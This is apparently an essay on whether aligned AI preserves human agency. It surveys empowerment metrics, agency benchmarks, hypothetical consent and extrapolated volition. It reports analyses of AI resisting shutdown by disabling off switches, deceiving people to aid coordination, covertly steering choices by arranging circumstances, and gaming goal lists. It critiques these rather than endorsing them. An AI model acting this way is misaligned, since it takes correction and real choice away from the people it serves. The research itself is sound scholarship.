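Empowerment describes what a person can do in the world and treats the person as fixed. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) considered what happens when the person changes. They argued that an AI that successfully served people's intentions would tend to erode their agency, even if it was truthful and did not seek power.

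Mitelut and colleagues started from the fact that people's intentions have causes, and that a powerful AI would be one of them. An AI that tries to satisfy people's intentions can either solve their problems or make their intentions easier to satisfy, and the second may be simpler when the problems are hard. They therefore expected such an AI to make people more predictable and their goals fewer and simpler.

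People might not notice how much an AI influences them, because they can feel in control without being in control. Psychologists call this feeling the *sense of agency*. On one theory, the brain produces it when the result of an action matches what the brain predicted, and on another, when the result matches a conscious intention. On either theory the feeling can be wrong, and some experiments suggest that subliminal cues can induce it. People could therefore feel that they were choosing freely while an AI did more and more to shape their choices, so their approval would be poor evidence that they still had agency.

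As a remedy, the paper proposes making agency a separate goal for the AI. It defines a person's agency at a given time as a sum over the goals available to them, each weighted by how much it would contribute to long-term well-being and how able the person is to achieve it. A plain sum would let a big improvement in one goal offset the complete loss of another, so the formula adds a penalty whenever any goal loses value. The penalty can be so large that no economic gain outweighs the loss.

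Mitelut and colleagues illustrated the problem by simulating a person who chooses repeatedly among four options. In one simulation, the options paid 1, 4, 10 and 100, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each was worth 1 on average. The person chose at random 10,000 times while an AI updated its estimate of each option's value after every result. Over ten runs, the AI rated the four options best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively. It had preferences that the person didn't share because some payoffs were more erratic than others.

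In another simulation, the value of each of the four options to the person drifted at random, to represent the ordinary influence of the world. The person kept choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it estimated the person valued most. Recommending an option slightly raised its value to the person, but this effect was only 1/200 the size of the random influence. By the end of 10,000 steps, the person was choosing one option almost every time. The person also collected more reward than without the AI, so a measure of welfare might have shown an improvement.

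A rough calculation shows how such a small nudge could matter. Random pushes up and down mostly cancel, so 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100 times the size of one. If 10,000 nudges all favour the same option, none cancel, so even if each is 1/200 the size of a random push, together they add up to 50 times the size of one. Once an option is ahead, the AI recommends it more, which keeps it ahead.

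But the researchers built the crucial effect into the model by assuming that a recommendation makes people value an option more. The simulated person never resists, gets bored or wants to keep other options open. They also have no initial reason to prefer one option, so little stops their values from changing. The simulations show that a weak but consistent influence can narrow someone's choices even when the AI is honest and knows exactly what they value, but not how strong this influence would be on real people.

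The person could have picked any of the four options right up to the end. Measuring empowerment would therefore not have revealed the loss, because the person had lost only the wish to use those options.

In one variation, which resembles CEV more closely, the AI learned the person's values at the start and never updated them, much as CEV might extrapolate humanity's volition once and then act on it. This slowed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. The researchers prevented it only by capping how far the AI could change the value of an option, a result they described as trivial.

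One could reply that people value their agency, so an AI that understood human values would protect it, which fits Yudkowsky's expectations for CEV. Mitelut and colleagues anticipated this and argued that agency must be a separate and primary goal, because an AI that treats it as one value among many can trade it away. Their argument is strongest against an AI that keeps adjusting to what people currently approve of. It applies less to CEV, which is meant to go beyond current approval, but how well CEV would protect agency depends on how strongly people's extrapolated selves would want freedom.

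### An AI that aims at human power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham went further and made people's power the AI's main goal. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) they proposed an AI that neither knows nor guesses what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and asks how likely they would be to attain each one if they tried. The person's power in a given situation is

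*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ,

where *V*(*g*) is the probability of attaining goal *g*, the sum covers all the possible goals, and ζ is a number greater than 1. They used ζ = 2, which makes reliable options count for more than uncertain ones.

On the ferry with four working buttons, the woman can reach each island with probability 1, so the squared probabilities sum to 4 and her power is 2 bits. Under the guardian, one island has a probability of 1 and the others 0, so her power is 0. With the random wheel, each island has a probability of 1/4 whatever she presses, so the sum is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 and her power is −2 bits. This measure ranks the random wheel below the guardian, whereas empowerment gives both 0. It also depends on what people know. Without labels she might press buttons at random, so an AI trying to increase her power would have a reason to label them.

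When the AI combines different people's power, it gives the most weight to those who have least. Heitzig and Potham's formula prevents it from taking away one person's last choice between two options to give another person more power, however much more. They then added up power over time, giving somewhat less weight to the distant future. They had the AI favour actions that raised this total but not always pick the highest-scoring one, which they hoped would limit the damage if the measure had missed something.

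The protection for a person's last choice is weaker in a large population. Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives a revised version of the formulas from explicit axioms. It shows that this protection holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 other people, each of whom starts with a choice between two options, where ξ sets how strongly the AI's objective penalizes inequality. Their 2025 experiment used ξ = 1, which protects someone against gains to one other person but not to two. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33.

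The experiment put a simulated human and a robot in a small grid, with a locked door between the human and its goal, a green square. The robot had no information about the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Opening the door let the human reach more squares, so the robot could help without information about which one was the goal. The experiment demonstrates the idea neatly, but it used only one obstacle and one simulated human, and it did not involve real people.

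The rest of the case comes from mathematical analysis of simple situations. An AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible, whereas this one would stop adding options when more of them made people choose so badly that they lost power overall. It might also ask people to confirm their orders. In one example in Heitzig and Potham's later paper, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the AI asks for confirmation once before acting.

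The analysis of off switches is less reassuring. Suppose people have one button that pauses the AI and another that destroys it, and the AI can disable either. In most settings it disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently take away the power its help gives people. It usually leaves the pause button working, but may disable that too if it thinks people are likely to use it or if its help makes a large enough difference. A dominant AI's help could make an enormous difference, so it might disable both buttons, taking away people's choice about whether to keep it in order to preserve the other choices its help gives them.

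Heitzig and Potham also expected that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, and that it might gain more power than the people it was helping. They were unsure whether such effects would be bad, since the AI would cause them only when they increased human power as the formula measures it. That reply is weak because it assumes that the formula measures the right thing, which is still in question.

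Their measure still doesn't distinguish important choices from trivial ones. Under one of its axioms, *neutrality*, a person's power depends on how attainable the various goals are, not on which goals they are. If each shade of paint is listed as a possible goal, someone who can choose only among 1,000 shades has about 10 bits of power, while someone who can choose among eight careers has 3. The result therefore depends on who draws up the list and how finely they divide it. Heitzig and Potham warned that the choice of goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate lists. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues noted that a robot maximising this kind of measure could game the choice of goals.

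### What present AI assistants do to agency

Researchers have begun to measure how existing AI assistants affect people's agency. These systems are far from dominant, but studying them shows what people do when a capable adviser is always available.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defined agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. It tested 25 language models with 3,000 simulated requests, covering six kinds of behaviour: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Another language model marked each answer by deducting points from 10. In one test, a student wanted help understanding a statistical result without being told the answer. A response that asked guiding questions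 scored 10, and one that explained the answer scored 0.

Support for agency was generally low to moderate and varied a lot between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. The value manipulation tests involved users with unusual values, such as a fondness for palindromes, who had to choose between that value and something conventional like money. An assistant lost points for steering them towards the conventional choice.

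To check the marking, the researchers compared scores from four leading language models and, for some answers, from 468 people. They warned against treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or as a score to maximise. The benchmark tests what an assistant writes in reply to an invented user, so it can't show whether real users end up with more control over their lives.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million of real users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They considered people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgements were not authentically theirs, or their actions didn't fit their values. Since they could rarely tell from a conversation what someone did next, they mostly measured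 the potential for disempowerment.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. That is at most about 1,500 conversations in the sample, but so many people use AI assistants that even a low rate could affect many of them. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, some users asked the AI to write complete romantic messages and tell them when to send them, and they appeared to send the messages as written. A few later regretted messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

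Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggested that this might reflect either a conflict between what people like at the time and what is good for them in the long run, or a robust human desire to defer. Under CEV, an AI that extrapolated people's volitions correctly would return any decisions they would regret giving up. It might take over more decisions if people really do want to defer.

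The share of user feedback showing moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers didn't know why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different kinds of users may have started sending feedback.

Situational disempowerment describes whether a person sees clearly and acts from their own values, but not how much they can change. Empowerment has roughly the opposite limitation. Sharma and colleagues wrote that even a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of their situation. On their definition, people under a dominant AI could avoid disempowerment entirely if they understood their position and behaved authentically, even if nothing important depended on them. A measure of empowerment would detect that loss of influence, but it would miss the narrowing in Mitelut and colleagues' simulations, which a study like Sharma and colleagues' might detect.

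The two studies show that some people hand over personal decisions without pressure from a power they can't resist, but they can't show how much agency people would have under a dominant AI. Today's users can close the window, ask a friend or switch to another assistant, and their governments can regulate the company that made it. The benchmark also assumes that an assistant shouldn't make important decisions for people after a short exchange. That is sensible when the assistant knows little and makes mistakes, but a dominant AI might know a person extremely well and nearly always be right. There would then have to be some reason other than the AI's errors to leave the decision to that person.

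Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proposed a measure that could come closer to detecting a benevolent guardian. It separates getting what one wants from getting it by one's own efforts, by comparing how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would have achieved it anyway. Suppose there are four possible goals, and an AI fulfils all of them for the woman whatever she pursues. The score is 0, because she would have succeeded anyway. If she always gets the goal she pursues and no other, the score is 2 bits. Researchers could estimate the score from records of how people use a system, but someone still has to list the goals and label which ones people pursued and achieved.

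### Deciding which choices matter

A measure that ignores people's values can at least warn that a person lacks control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that being able to reliably attain whichever of four separate goals one chooses requires at least 2 bits of empowerment. A person with 0 bits therefore can't be choosing among their goals, whatever those goals are. A high score doesn't establish that the person has any useful control, as the board of switches shows. The score would also rarely be 0 in practice, because people's actions leave traces almost everywhere, and these keep it above 0 unless someone first decides which parts of the world to leave out of the measurement.

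The measure has to give some outcomes more weight than others, or a choice of wall colour could count as much as a choice of career. The weights could come from a fixed list. Mitelut and colleagues suggested starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which covers matters such as liberty, slavery and freedom of opinion. This would prevent an AI from offsetting a loss of liberty by offering more paint colours. But the people who chose the list would be deciding what mattered to everyone, including people not yet born. They could also get it wrong, as Yudkowsky feared he would with a bill of rights.

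The weights could instead come from what people want. Heitzig and Potham suggested that their AI might learn which goals people are likely to have and weight the goals accordingly. Depending on how quickly it learned, it would fall between an AI that only empowers people and one that only serves their wishes. But people's present wishes may rest on mistakes, or the AI may have shaped them. To correct for this, the AI would have to extrapolate people's volitions.

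The measure would then depend on the thing it was supposed to check. Suppose the AI wrongly concludes that the woman cares about slipways and hardly at all about leaving town. It builds the slipway wherever she plants her flag and keeps her in town. If it uses the same model of her values to measure her influence, it will find that she has a great deal, because she controls what it believes she cares about.

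This danger would be smaller if the weights came from a different source, such as the woman and her neighbours ranking broad kinds of decision themselves. They would probably rank leaving town well above the colour of a wall. Their ranking would be crude, and they might regret parts of it after more thought. But its mistakes would be less likely to match the AI's, so it could help people find some errors that they would miss if they used only the AI's own measure. Using their ranking would also defeat part of the purpose of extrapolation, since the AI would have to respect the choices that people now think important, even where it predicted that they would change their minds.

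## Whether a decision worked out by the AI is still the person's own

Suppose the AI accepts the neighbours' ranking and treats leaving town as one of the decisions that matter most. A shipyard on another coast has offered the woman a job, and she has until Friday to answer. The AI could predict her answer, send it for her before she has made up her mind, or arrange things so that she gives a particular answer. She might turn the job down and be just as happy about it in every case, but the decision might be more her own in some cases than in others.

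### Predicting the decision

Suppose the AI works out on Monday that a woman will turn down a job on Friday, but doesn't tell anyone or act on the prediction. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that this foreknowledge doesn't make the decision any less her own, because she has always been in a similar position. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the state of the world on Monday already determines what she will do on Friday, yet people don't usually conclude that physics makes her decisions for her.

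The argument relies on *compatibilism*, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. For a compatibilist, whether a decision is her own depends on the kind of cause behind it. Staying is her decision if she stays because she cares more about her friends and her half-finished boat than about the pay, but not if she stays because someone has locked her in. Her body obeys the laws of physics in both cases, so those laws can't make the difference. Yudkowsky took a similar view of values, holding that the physical explanation for why anyone says liberty matters doesn't make it matter any less.

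Some people reject compatibilism and think that if earlier causes fix her answer, she isn't free. On their view, she wasn't free before the AI existed either, so its prediction still doesn't make her less free.

*Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, an earlier post by the same author, compares a person to a program's source code. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and may rearrange them heavily to make them run faster. What the machine does still follows from what the source code meant, even if someone later deletes that code. Similarly, an AI that simulated the woman accurately would get its answer from her way of reasoning, just as her brain does.

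The post also describes the AI showing her a formal proof of what she will do. If the proof's conclusion is that she will decline the job, she can read it and take the job anyway, which would make the proof wrong. The proof would be the reason for her answer only if she made a practice of following such proofs, which the post calls "no way to live". Commenters objected that a capable AI would account for the proof's effect on her by looking for one she would follow after reading it, and might control her other circumstances too. The objection is fair, but an AI that chooses what to show her in this way is influencing her decision as well as predicting it.

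*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* also makes the stronger claim that an AI isn't following a person's decision unless it consults how that person would decide. Suppose the AI knows that 97 out of 100 boat restorers turn down such jobs, and so predicts that she will too. The prediction is probably right, but she had no part in it. To follow her decision, the AI would have to work out how she herself would weigh her friends against the pay. The post concludes that humans will always be necessary for finding out what they would decide, however intelligent the AI is.

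CEV might not meet this standard. Yudkowsky speculated that very crude models of present-day people, based on little information, might be enough to predict some of what humanity would want. An AI that used such models might do what people would wish, but it would be acting more on a prediction of their wishes than on decisions they had made.

The standard also requires little contact with the living person. The post would have the AI consult how someone decides across many hypothetical life histories in which nothing tampers with that person. It allows that people could keep their influence even if they existed only in the AI's imagination. The AI could therefore consult the woman in this sense without asking her anything. Her values and reasoning would influence what happens, but she would not have brought it about by making a decision.

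The main weakness of the comparison with physics is that physics has no aims, so it can't use what will happen on Friday. An AI that knows on Monday what she will answer on Friday has four days to exploit that answer or change it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which makes the same comparison, points out that physics governs people in minute detail without coercing their will, and that an AI could adopt non-coercion as an aim. But people would then depend on the AI having that aim, whereas physics is non-coercive without needing one.

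Predicting the woman's decision therefore doesn't interfere with it, as long as the AI doesn't act on the prediction. She might still dislike being so predictable. One participant in *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* imagined an AI that limited its ability to predict people, out of respect for that feeling.

### Acting before the person has decided

Suppose that on Wednesday the AI, certain of her answer, writes to the shipyard and declines the job. The comparison with physics helps less here, because she would have written the letter only after deciding, whereas the AI wrote it before she had decided. By Friday she has no offer left to consider.

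The AI's best defence is that the person would have agreed to its decision. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*, consent that a person has not given but would give under certain conditions. A common example is a patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious and needs a blood transfusion to survive. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for a transfusion. She can't give it, but she would if she were awake, and that seems to make the transfusion permissible.

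In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2017) considered two reasons to doubt that hypothetical consent matters. One is that it isn't consent, just as water that would have been there under other conditions doesn't help if you are thirsty. The other is that it seems to add no reason of its own. Whatever would have led a patient to agree to treatment, such as her wish to go on living, already gives her doctors a reason to treat her.

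Enoch replied with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds. He was sure that even if surviving would be equally good for both patients, there was some moral difference between treating one and treating the other, and the natural explanation is that only one of them would have agreed. The Christian Scientist's hypothetical refusal counts even if the doctors don't share her religion or know why she would refuse.

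A third unconscious patient would also have refused, but only because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thought the doctors could treat him. This patient may see his fear as something to overcome, while the Christian Scientist's refusal is part of who she takes herself to be. Treating her would be a kind of assault on her self. CEV makes a similar distinction when it extrapolates people as "more the people we wished we were" and leaves out Fred's hatred of Steve.

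### Two kinds of autonomy

Enoch used these cases to separate two concerns that are both called autonomy. *Nonalienation* means being able to live by one's own deep commitments. *Sovereignty* means having the final say over matters that are one's own to decide.

Enoch's example of sovereignty is a dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. He has no deep commitment to salt, so she isn't alienating him from anything. But it is his body and his dinner, and if he insists, the decision should be his. She can't justify refusing by saying that he would have decided differently under other conditions. Enoch concluded that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation but not the concern for sovereignty.

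Extrapolated volition is a form of hypothetical consent, so the same limit applies to it. If the AI has judged the woman correctly, turning down the job fits her commitments, but the AI still made a decision that was hers to make. Better predictions wouldn't solve this. Enoch cites an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. If the woman is like the colleague, an AI that predicted her perfectly would know both that she would decline the job and that she would object to the AI declining it for her.

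Extrapolation that goes too far may also fail to provide nonalienation. Enoch supposed that the Christian Scientist would have given up her religion if she had been rational, and still thought that treating her would be an assault on her self. An AI that extrapolated what she would want if she knew more might model her without her faith and then approve the transfusion. It would be acting for a person she might have become, against her actual commitments. Fred's diamond is an easier case because learning which box it is in doesn't change what he cares about.

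Someone's commitments can also conflict with the decision they would make. Enoch described a believer who is just as devout but who, if awake, would be so tempted to go on living that he would ask for the transfusion. Enoch wasn't sure what the doctors should do if this patient arrived unconscious. They would treat him if they followed what he would say if awake, but let him die if they followed what the person he wishes he were would say, unless learning more would change his religion. An AI that claimed to follow the man's own decision would first have to choose between these two predictions.

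The unconscious patient is also a special case because nobody can ask her. In another of Enoch's examples, a stranger is about to cross an unsafe bridge. You share no language with him and an interpreter would take too long, so you hold him back. A dominant AI would rarely have such a reason not to ask. It could speak the stranger's language, and it could have asked the woman about the job on Wednesday. When it couldn't usefully ask, the reason would mostly be that the person couldn't understand the question or the answer. In those cases, what the person would agree to may also have little to do with their present commitments.

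### Mistakes and refusals

Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that, contrary to a widespread belief, neither ignorance nor false beliefs make a person less autonomous in their decisions. If he is right, Fred's choice of box A was fully autonomous even though it won't get him the diamond. Someone defending an AI that gives him box B could then say it did him a favour, but not that it restored his autonomy by correcting his mistake.

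Ordinary people may agree with Taylor. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* describes studies in which participants regarded a patient's consent as valid if the patient was capable of making autonomous decisions, even if the decision itself was neither rational nor authentic. The studies concerned agreement to medical treatment, so they don't settle whether an AI should obey a mistaken refusal. But they give some reason to doubt that a wiser version of a person automatically has more authority than the actual person.

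Yudkowsky wanted people to accept a friend's informed refusal, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. His reasons were that people extrapolate badly and like to meddle. An AI might do neither, and then those reasons would not count against its overruling Fred. Sovereignty would still be a reason not to overrule him, because it applies even when the other party is right, as Enoch's daughter may be about the salt.

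Yudkowsky warned about the opposite danger, a genie that obeys. He imagined giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly tells it to stop talking back and follow orders, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky didn't consider this helping Fred, and saw little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet". A participant in the discussion of control proposed something very similar as a good outcome, an AI that never manipulates people and does what they ask in the spirit they meant it. If they told it to become a paperclip maximiser, it would do so, perhaps after showing a pop-up box to confirm.

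Sovereignty doesn't require such a genie, because it covers only matters that are a person's own to decide. If Fred's wish would burn down the village, the genie can refuse without taking over a decision that belonged to him. Refusal is harder to justify if the wish endangers only Fred. Even then, refusing him a dangerous potion leaves him as he was, whereas making him drink a healthy one does something to him that he has rejected. Yudkowsky's warning supports an AI that refuses some of Fred's wishes, but it doesn't show that the AI may go ahead with something Fred has refused.

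There may be emergencies in which the AI should overrule Fred. In an example from Enoch, a composer appears to have made a mistake in her score but insists that she hasn't. Other people might have reasons to correct it, and might even do so out of respect for her deeper commitments, but they can't plausibly claim to be respecting her sovereignty. Similarly, an AI might be right to save Fred against his will, but it would be wrong to call this Fred's decision.

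### Arranging the circumstances

Now suppose the AI sends no letter and lets the woman answer for herself. It only arranges for an old friend to visit on Thursday evening and for the shipyard's brochure to arrive when she is tired. On Friday she turns down the job, without anyone having lied to her or overruled her.

The AI that times a person's sip of water uses the same method. The commenter who described it thought people might keep their agency even though they had lost all control.

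A single sip is plausibly still the person's own decision. If the AI warms the room slightly, the person drinks for their own reason, which is that they are thirsty. They could have left the glass alone, and the water would have stayed in it, so their decision has an effect, unlike the buttons on the guardian's ferry. Measured empowerment would therefore not fall at that moment.

But the commenter's AI does the same with everything else in the world. People would still weigh reasons and act on them, but they would only ever decide what the AI preferred. Mitelut and colleagues described human agency as human control over the world, so by their definition people who lost all control would lose all agency. If agency is instead the ability to form one's own aims and bring about outcomes by one's own decisions, the commenter is half right, because people would still bring about outcomes by deciding.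 But the AI would have selected those decisions and, if it had been arranging people's circumstances for years, many of their aims too.

A commenter on *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* similarly argued that an AI controls a person's decision if it can predict how the person will respond to each set of circumstances and can choose the circumstances. The commenter compared this to someone putting a kettle on a lit stove, who controls whether the water boils without controlling each exchange of heat inside it. Another commenter said that the immediate cause of their actions would still lie within them, but the ultimate cause no longer would.

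The post's author replied that a strongly manipulated person is, in a sense, no longer present. If the AI has turned the woman into something else, the resulting decision isn't hers, so it is still true that nothing else can make her decisions. This reply works for an AI that rewrites her brain, but it is much less convincing when a friend has only come to visit, because she has the same memories and character as before. A commenter asked about people who repeat whatever a cult leader tells them. They are absent in a sense, but they still choose to obey and could stop.

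An opponent of compatibilism could use the woman's case against it. The same friend might have come on the same evening by chance. If she isn't free when the AI arranges her circumstances, even though she acts on her own reasons, the opponent could ask why she would be free when the same circumstances arise by chance.

A compatibilist can answer that chance doesn't adjust to a person's resistance, while the AI does. If she had been more inclined to leave, an ordinary visit from a friend might not have persuaded her to stay. The AI would have noticed her inclination and sent two friends, so the difference in her would have changed its method but not the outcome. This answer holds whether or not physics is deterministic. It also explains why the sip is more troubling than the comparison with physics suggests, since the laws of physics don't adjust to a person's inclinations to secure a particular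 outcome.

### When the AI arranges what the person would want

The AI might prefer that she stay only because, on reflection, she would want to. If she would have wanted to leave, it would have arranged for her to go. The outcome then depends on her values, which gives her some influence over it. One commenter imagined a superintelligence that hacks a self-driving car to bump into someone's car so that they meet a suitable partner at the right moment. The commenter compared this to a friend seating two people next to each other at a dinner party, and counted it as helping if done skilfully.

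The woman's meeting with her teacher, in the harbour town where the AI had steered her, was of this kind. It led to work she loves, so the concern for nonalienation seems to be satisfied. Sovereignty is satisfied too, at least in form, because she made every decision herself and the AI never overruled one. But she had the final say only in the way that voters under CEV would on their first day, when their decisions already match what the AI thinks they would want.

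*False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) starts from the view that consent is extremely important but often suspicious. Consent under a dominant AI would be suspicious even if the AI were benevolent, because the AI would have selected the conditions under which people consented. A dinner party host also sets some of the conditions for guests but has much less power over them, because guests often ignore the people beside them, can guess what the host is trying to do, and can decline the next invitation.

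An AI could leave more decisions to people by pursuing its preferences less thoroughly, which the commenter who described the sip called *slack*. An AI with slack might know exactly what someone was going to decide and still not act to bring about the decision it preferred. The commenter thought physical law would rule out an AI with no slack at all. But if slack exists only because the AI can't control everything, it might let people decide when to take a sip but not which career to choose.

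The AI couldn't provide slack just by doing nothing. If it knows that the woman will stay if her friend visits and leave if he doesn't, letting him miss his train also determines whether she stays. But it can refuse to choose circumstances for the sake of the decision they will produce. For example, it would give her the shipyard's brochure when it arrived, without waiting for her to be tired.

People would find it hard to check whether the AI was following such a rule, since the same brochure might reach her at the same hour either way. The AI could tell her afterwards what it had arranged and why, and let her change her answer. Many couples are happy to learn that a friend planned their first meeting, and she might be as glad about the visit. But Yudkowsky thought an AI running CEV would harm people by displaying its reasoning. If it kept silent for that reason, she would go on believing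 that her friend had called by chance.

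## Whether extrapolation gives one definite answer

If the friend had missed his train on Thursday, the woman would have gone to the shipyard. An AI that acts on her extrapolated volition has to look past such accidents to what she would want on reflection. But reflection takes time, and if she spent years thinking, chance would also affect which friends she met and which books she read first. If such accidents can change her conclusions, she may have no single extrapolated volition for the AI to find.

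This problem would remain even if the AI could predict her perfectly. Suppose it knows what she would conclude after every possible course of reflection, and she would leave after some and stay after others. The question of what she would want if she thought for longer still has more than one answer until someone specifies which course of reflection they mean.

The result of extrapolation depends on both the person and the method. The method includes what she learns and in what order, whom she talks to, how long she thinks, and which changes to her mind count as improvements. If every reasonable method gave the same result, it would come from her alone; otherwise, it also comes from whoever picked the method. The number of different results, rather than the number of methods, limits how much influence the builders have. If they can choose among 64 methods that produce only two different results,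 they have at most 1 bit of influence over the outcome.

How much power this gives the builders depends on what they can foresee. If they know what each method would produce, they can select a future by picking a method. If they pick blindly, their choice still affects the future, but they don't control how. Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers' choices might have a huge effect on humanity's destiny, but added that a bird chirping outside their window might too. The bird would have no control over that effect. The people whose volitions the AI extrapolates also wouldn't control whatever part of the future depends on such accidents or blind choices.

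Some methods clearly don't qualify. Yudkowsky noted that someone could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpreted the plant's waving leaves. Fred would object to that. The difficulty comes from methods that Fred would find equally acceptable but that give different answers.

### Mood and the order of arguments

Suppose the woman spends a winter reading about how to live. One book argues that the best lives leave something lasting behind, and another that they consist of time in good company. She reads the first in high spirits, having just finished a boat, and it convinces her. She then reads the second looking for weaknesses and finds some. If she had read the second book first, during a lonely week, she might have defended it instead. She would have weighed the same arguments honestly either way, and it's possible that neither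 version of her would have made a mistake the other could point out.

Such differences can grow. The woman who believes in lasting work takes on apprentices and makes friends who admire her boats. Ten years later she has good reasons for her view, many of which she found only because she already held it.

Nobody knows how much of what people value depends on accidents such as their mood or the order in which they read things. Fred will want the box with the diamond whatever his mood, and the order of his reading is unlikely to make him want a solar system full of paperclips. More thinking can undo an accident, since the woman could reread the second book, but it also gives new accidents more time to add up.

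A person's views might therefore stay fairly stable under modest extrapolation, but extreme extrapolation could lead to any of several different sets of views. If so, the builders have a reason to extrapolate only moderately, which would also keep the result closer to what the actual person could understand. They would still have to decide how much extrapolation counts as moderate.

Yudkowsky's own account of moral thinking makes some variation likely. He thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand theory of what to care about, so people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". People who discover an answer can reach the same one by different routes, but there is less reason to expect this of people who have to make a decision that nothing else settles.

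Averaging over many people removes part of the problem. Suppose a million people each choose between two answers depending on their mood, as if by tossing a coin. Nobody can predict any one person's choice, but the share choosing each answer will almost certainly be between 49.8% and 50.2%. However, averaging only removes accidents that push different people in different directions. If the method has everyone start by reading the same book, the book pushes them all the same way, and including more people doesn't weaken the effect.

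Researchers could measure some of this by giving two large groups the same arguments in opposite orders and comparing the views they end up with. They could also test whether an AI can predict what people will think after a weekend of discussion. But even very accurate predictions wouldn't answer the objection, because the AI could be right about the one weekend each person goes through even if a different weekend would have led them to a different view. People's views after a weekend are also a poor guide to what they would believe after growing up for fifty more years.

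### Comparing whole lives

The order of learning would matter less if the person knew everything relevant about every life open to her before judging any of them. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could be in this position.

To compare restoring boats with joining a silent religious order, the woman needs to know what each life is like for the person living it. Facts in a file may not be enough, so she might have to experience each life. But she can't properly experience some lives if she already knows the others. Part of living in a remote village without ever doubting its customs is having no idea of the alternatives. If she arrives with memories of a hundred other lives, she won't find out what that is like.

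The AI could instead have her live each life with no memory of the others, then return all the memories at the end and ask which life she prefers. But each life would have given her different standards. She would have come to think little of ambition as a nun and of silence as a shipbuilder. Her answer would depend on which standards she keeps, or how she blends them.

It's also unclear why this final judge should have authority over the actual woman. A being who remembers a hundred lives is more of a stranger to her than her neighbours are. It might see an ordinary human life much as a healthy adult sees life with severe brain damage. In an extreme case, it might think the ordinary life wasn't worth continuing.

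Another approach keeps these versions of her separate, so that each knows one life well, and lets them argue and vote. No single judge then has to understand everything. But the result depends on how many votes each life gets. Life at sea could count as one life or as fifty, depending on whether the AI treats fishing and ferrying, or work on different oceans, as separate lives.

These problems grow with the amount of information. Fred needs to learn only one fact about a box, and learning it doesn't make him a different person. The later definition of CEV on Arbital is much more vulnerable to them, because it is based on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew.

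### Considering every possible history

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* accepts that people depend heavily on what happens to them, and looks for something about a person that doesn't depend on it. A program's code alone determines how its computation continues, but events and other people help determine what a person does, and a superintelligence might change her at a fundamental level.

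The post's solution begins with the life stories a person could have under every possible combination of events and influences. What she does in each story depends partly on the events in it. But the whole collection depends only on her, because it covers how she would respond in every case, so it stays the same whichever events actually happen.

This deals with the friend's visit. The AI can decide whether he comes on the actual Thursday, but it can't change the fact that she would have left if he had missed his train. So if it acts on the whole collection, it gains nothing by manipulating the living woman, at least for the decisions it makes this way.

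The next step is to drop the histories in which she is no longer the one deciding, such as those in which something rewrites her brain. The post suggests keeping histories that contain no superintelligent AIs or "supercompetent swindlers", or in which her ability to think improves in mild and unintrusive ways. The outcomes of the remaining histories, taken together, would then be the standard for what she would legitimately decide.

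That leaves the questions of which histories are legitimate, what options they should contain and how to combine their results. The post proposes that the person should mostly answer these questions herself, from within the histories. It predicts that this will produce "some sort of fixpoint", roughly a set of rules under which she would choose those same rules.

The post claims that this gives a much more robust basis for a person's values than asking what she wants once she is already facing a superintelligent world. That is plausible, since the AI could influence her answer in that world. But the collection is stable only because it includes everything. In some histories the woman stays, in others she leaves, and in a few she joins a sect and comes to want different things. Someone has to filter and count the histories before the collection can give an answer about what she wants.

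Even counting the possible histories involves a choice, because there are endlessly many and the AI has to sample or weight them. If it counts histories separately when they differ only in what she ate for breakfast, one way of life could outnumber all the others just because it includes a great variety of breakfasts.

### Two filters and two answers

An invented example shows how much the filter can matter. The AI works out 100 histories in which the woman has no AI advisers and 100 in which she has them. She chooses to stay in the harbour town in 70 of the histories without advisers and in 40 of those with them.

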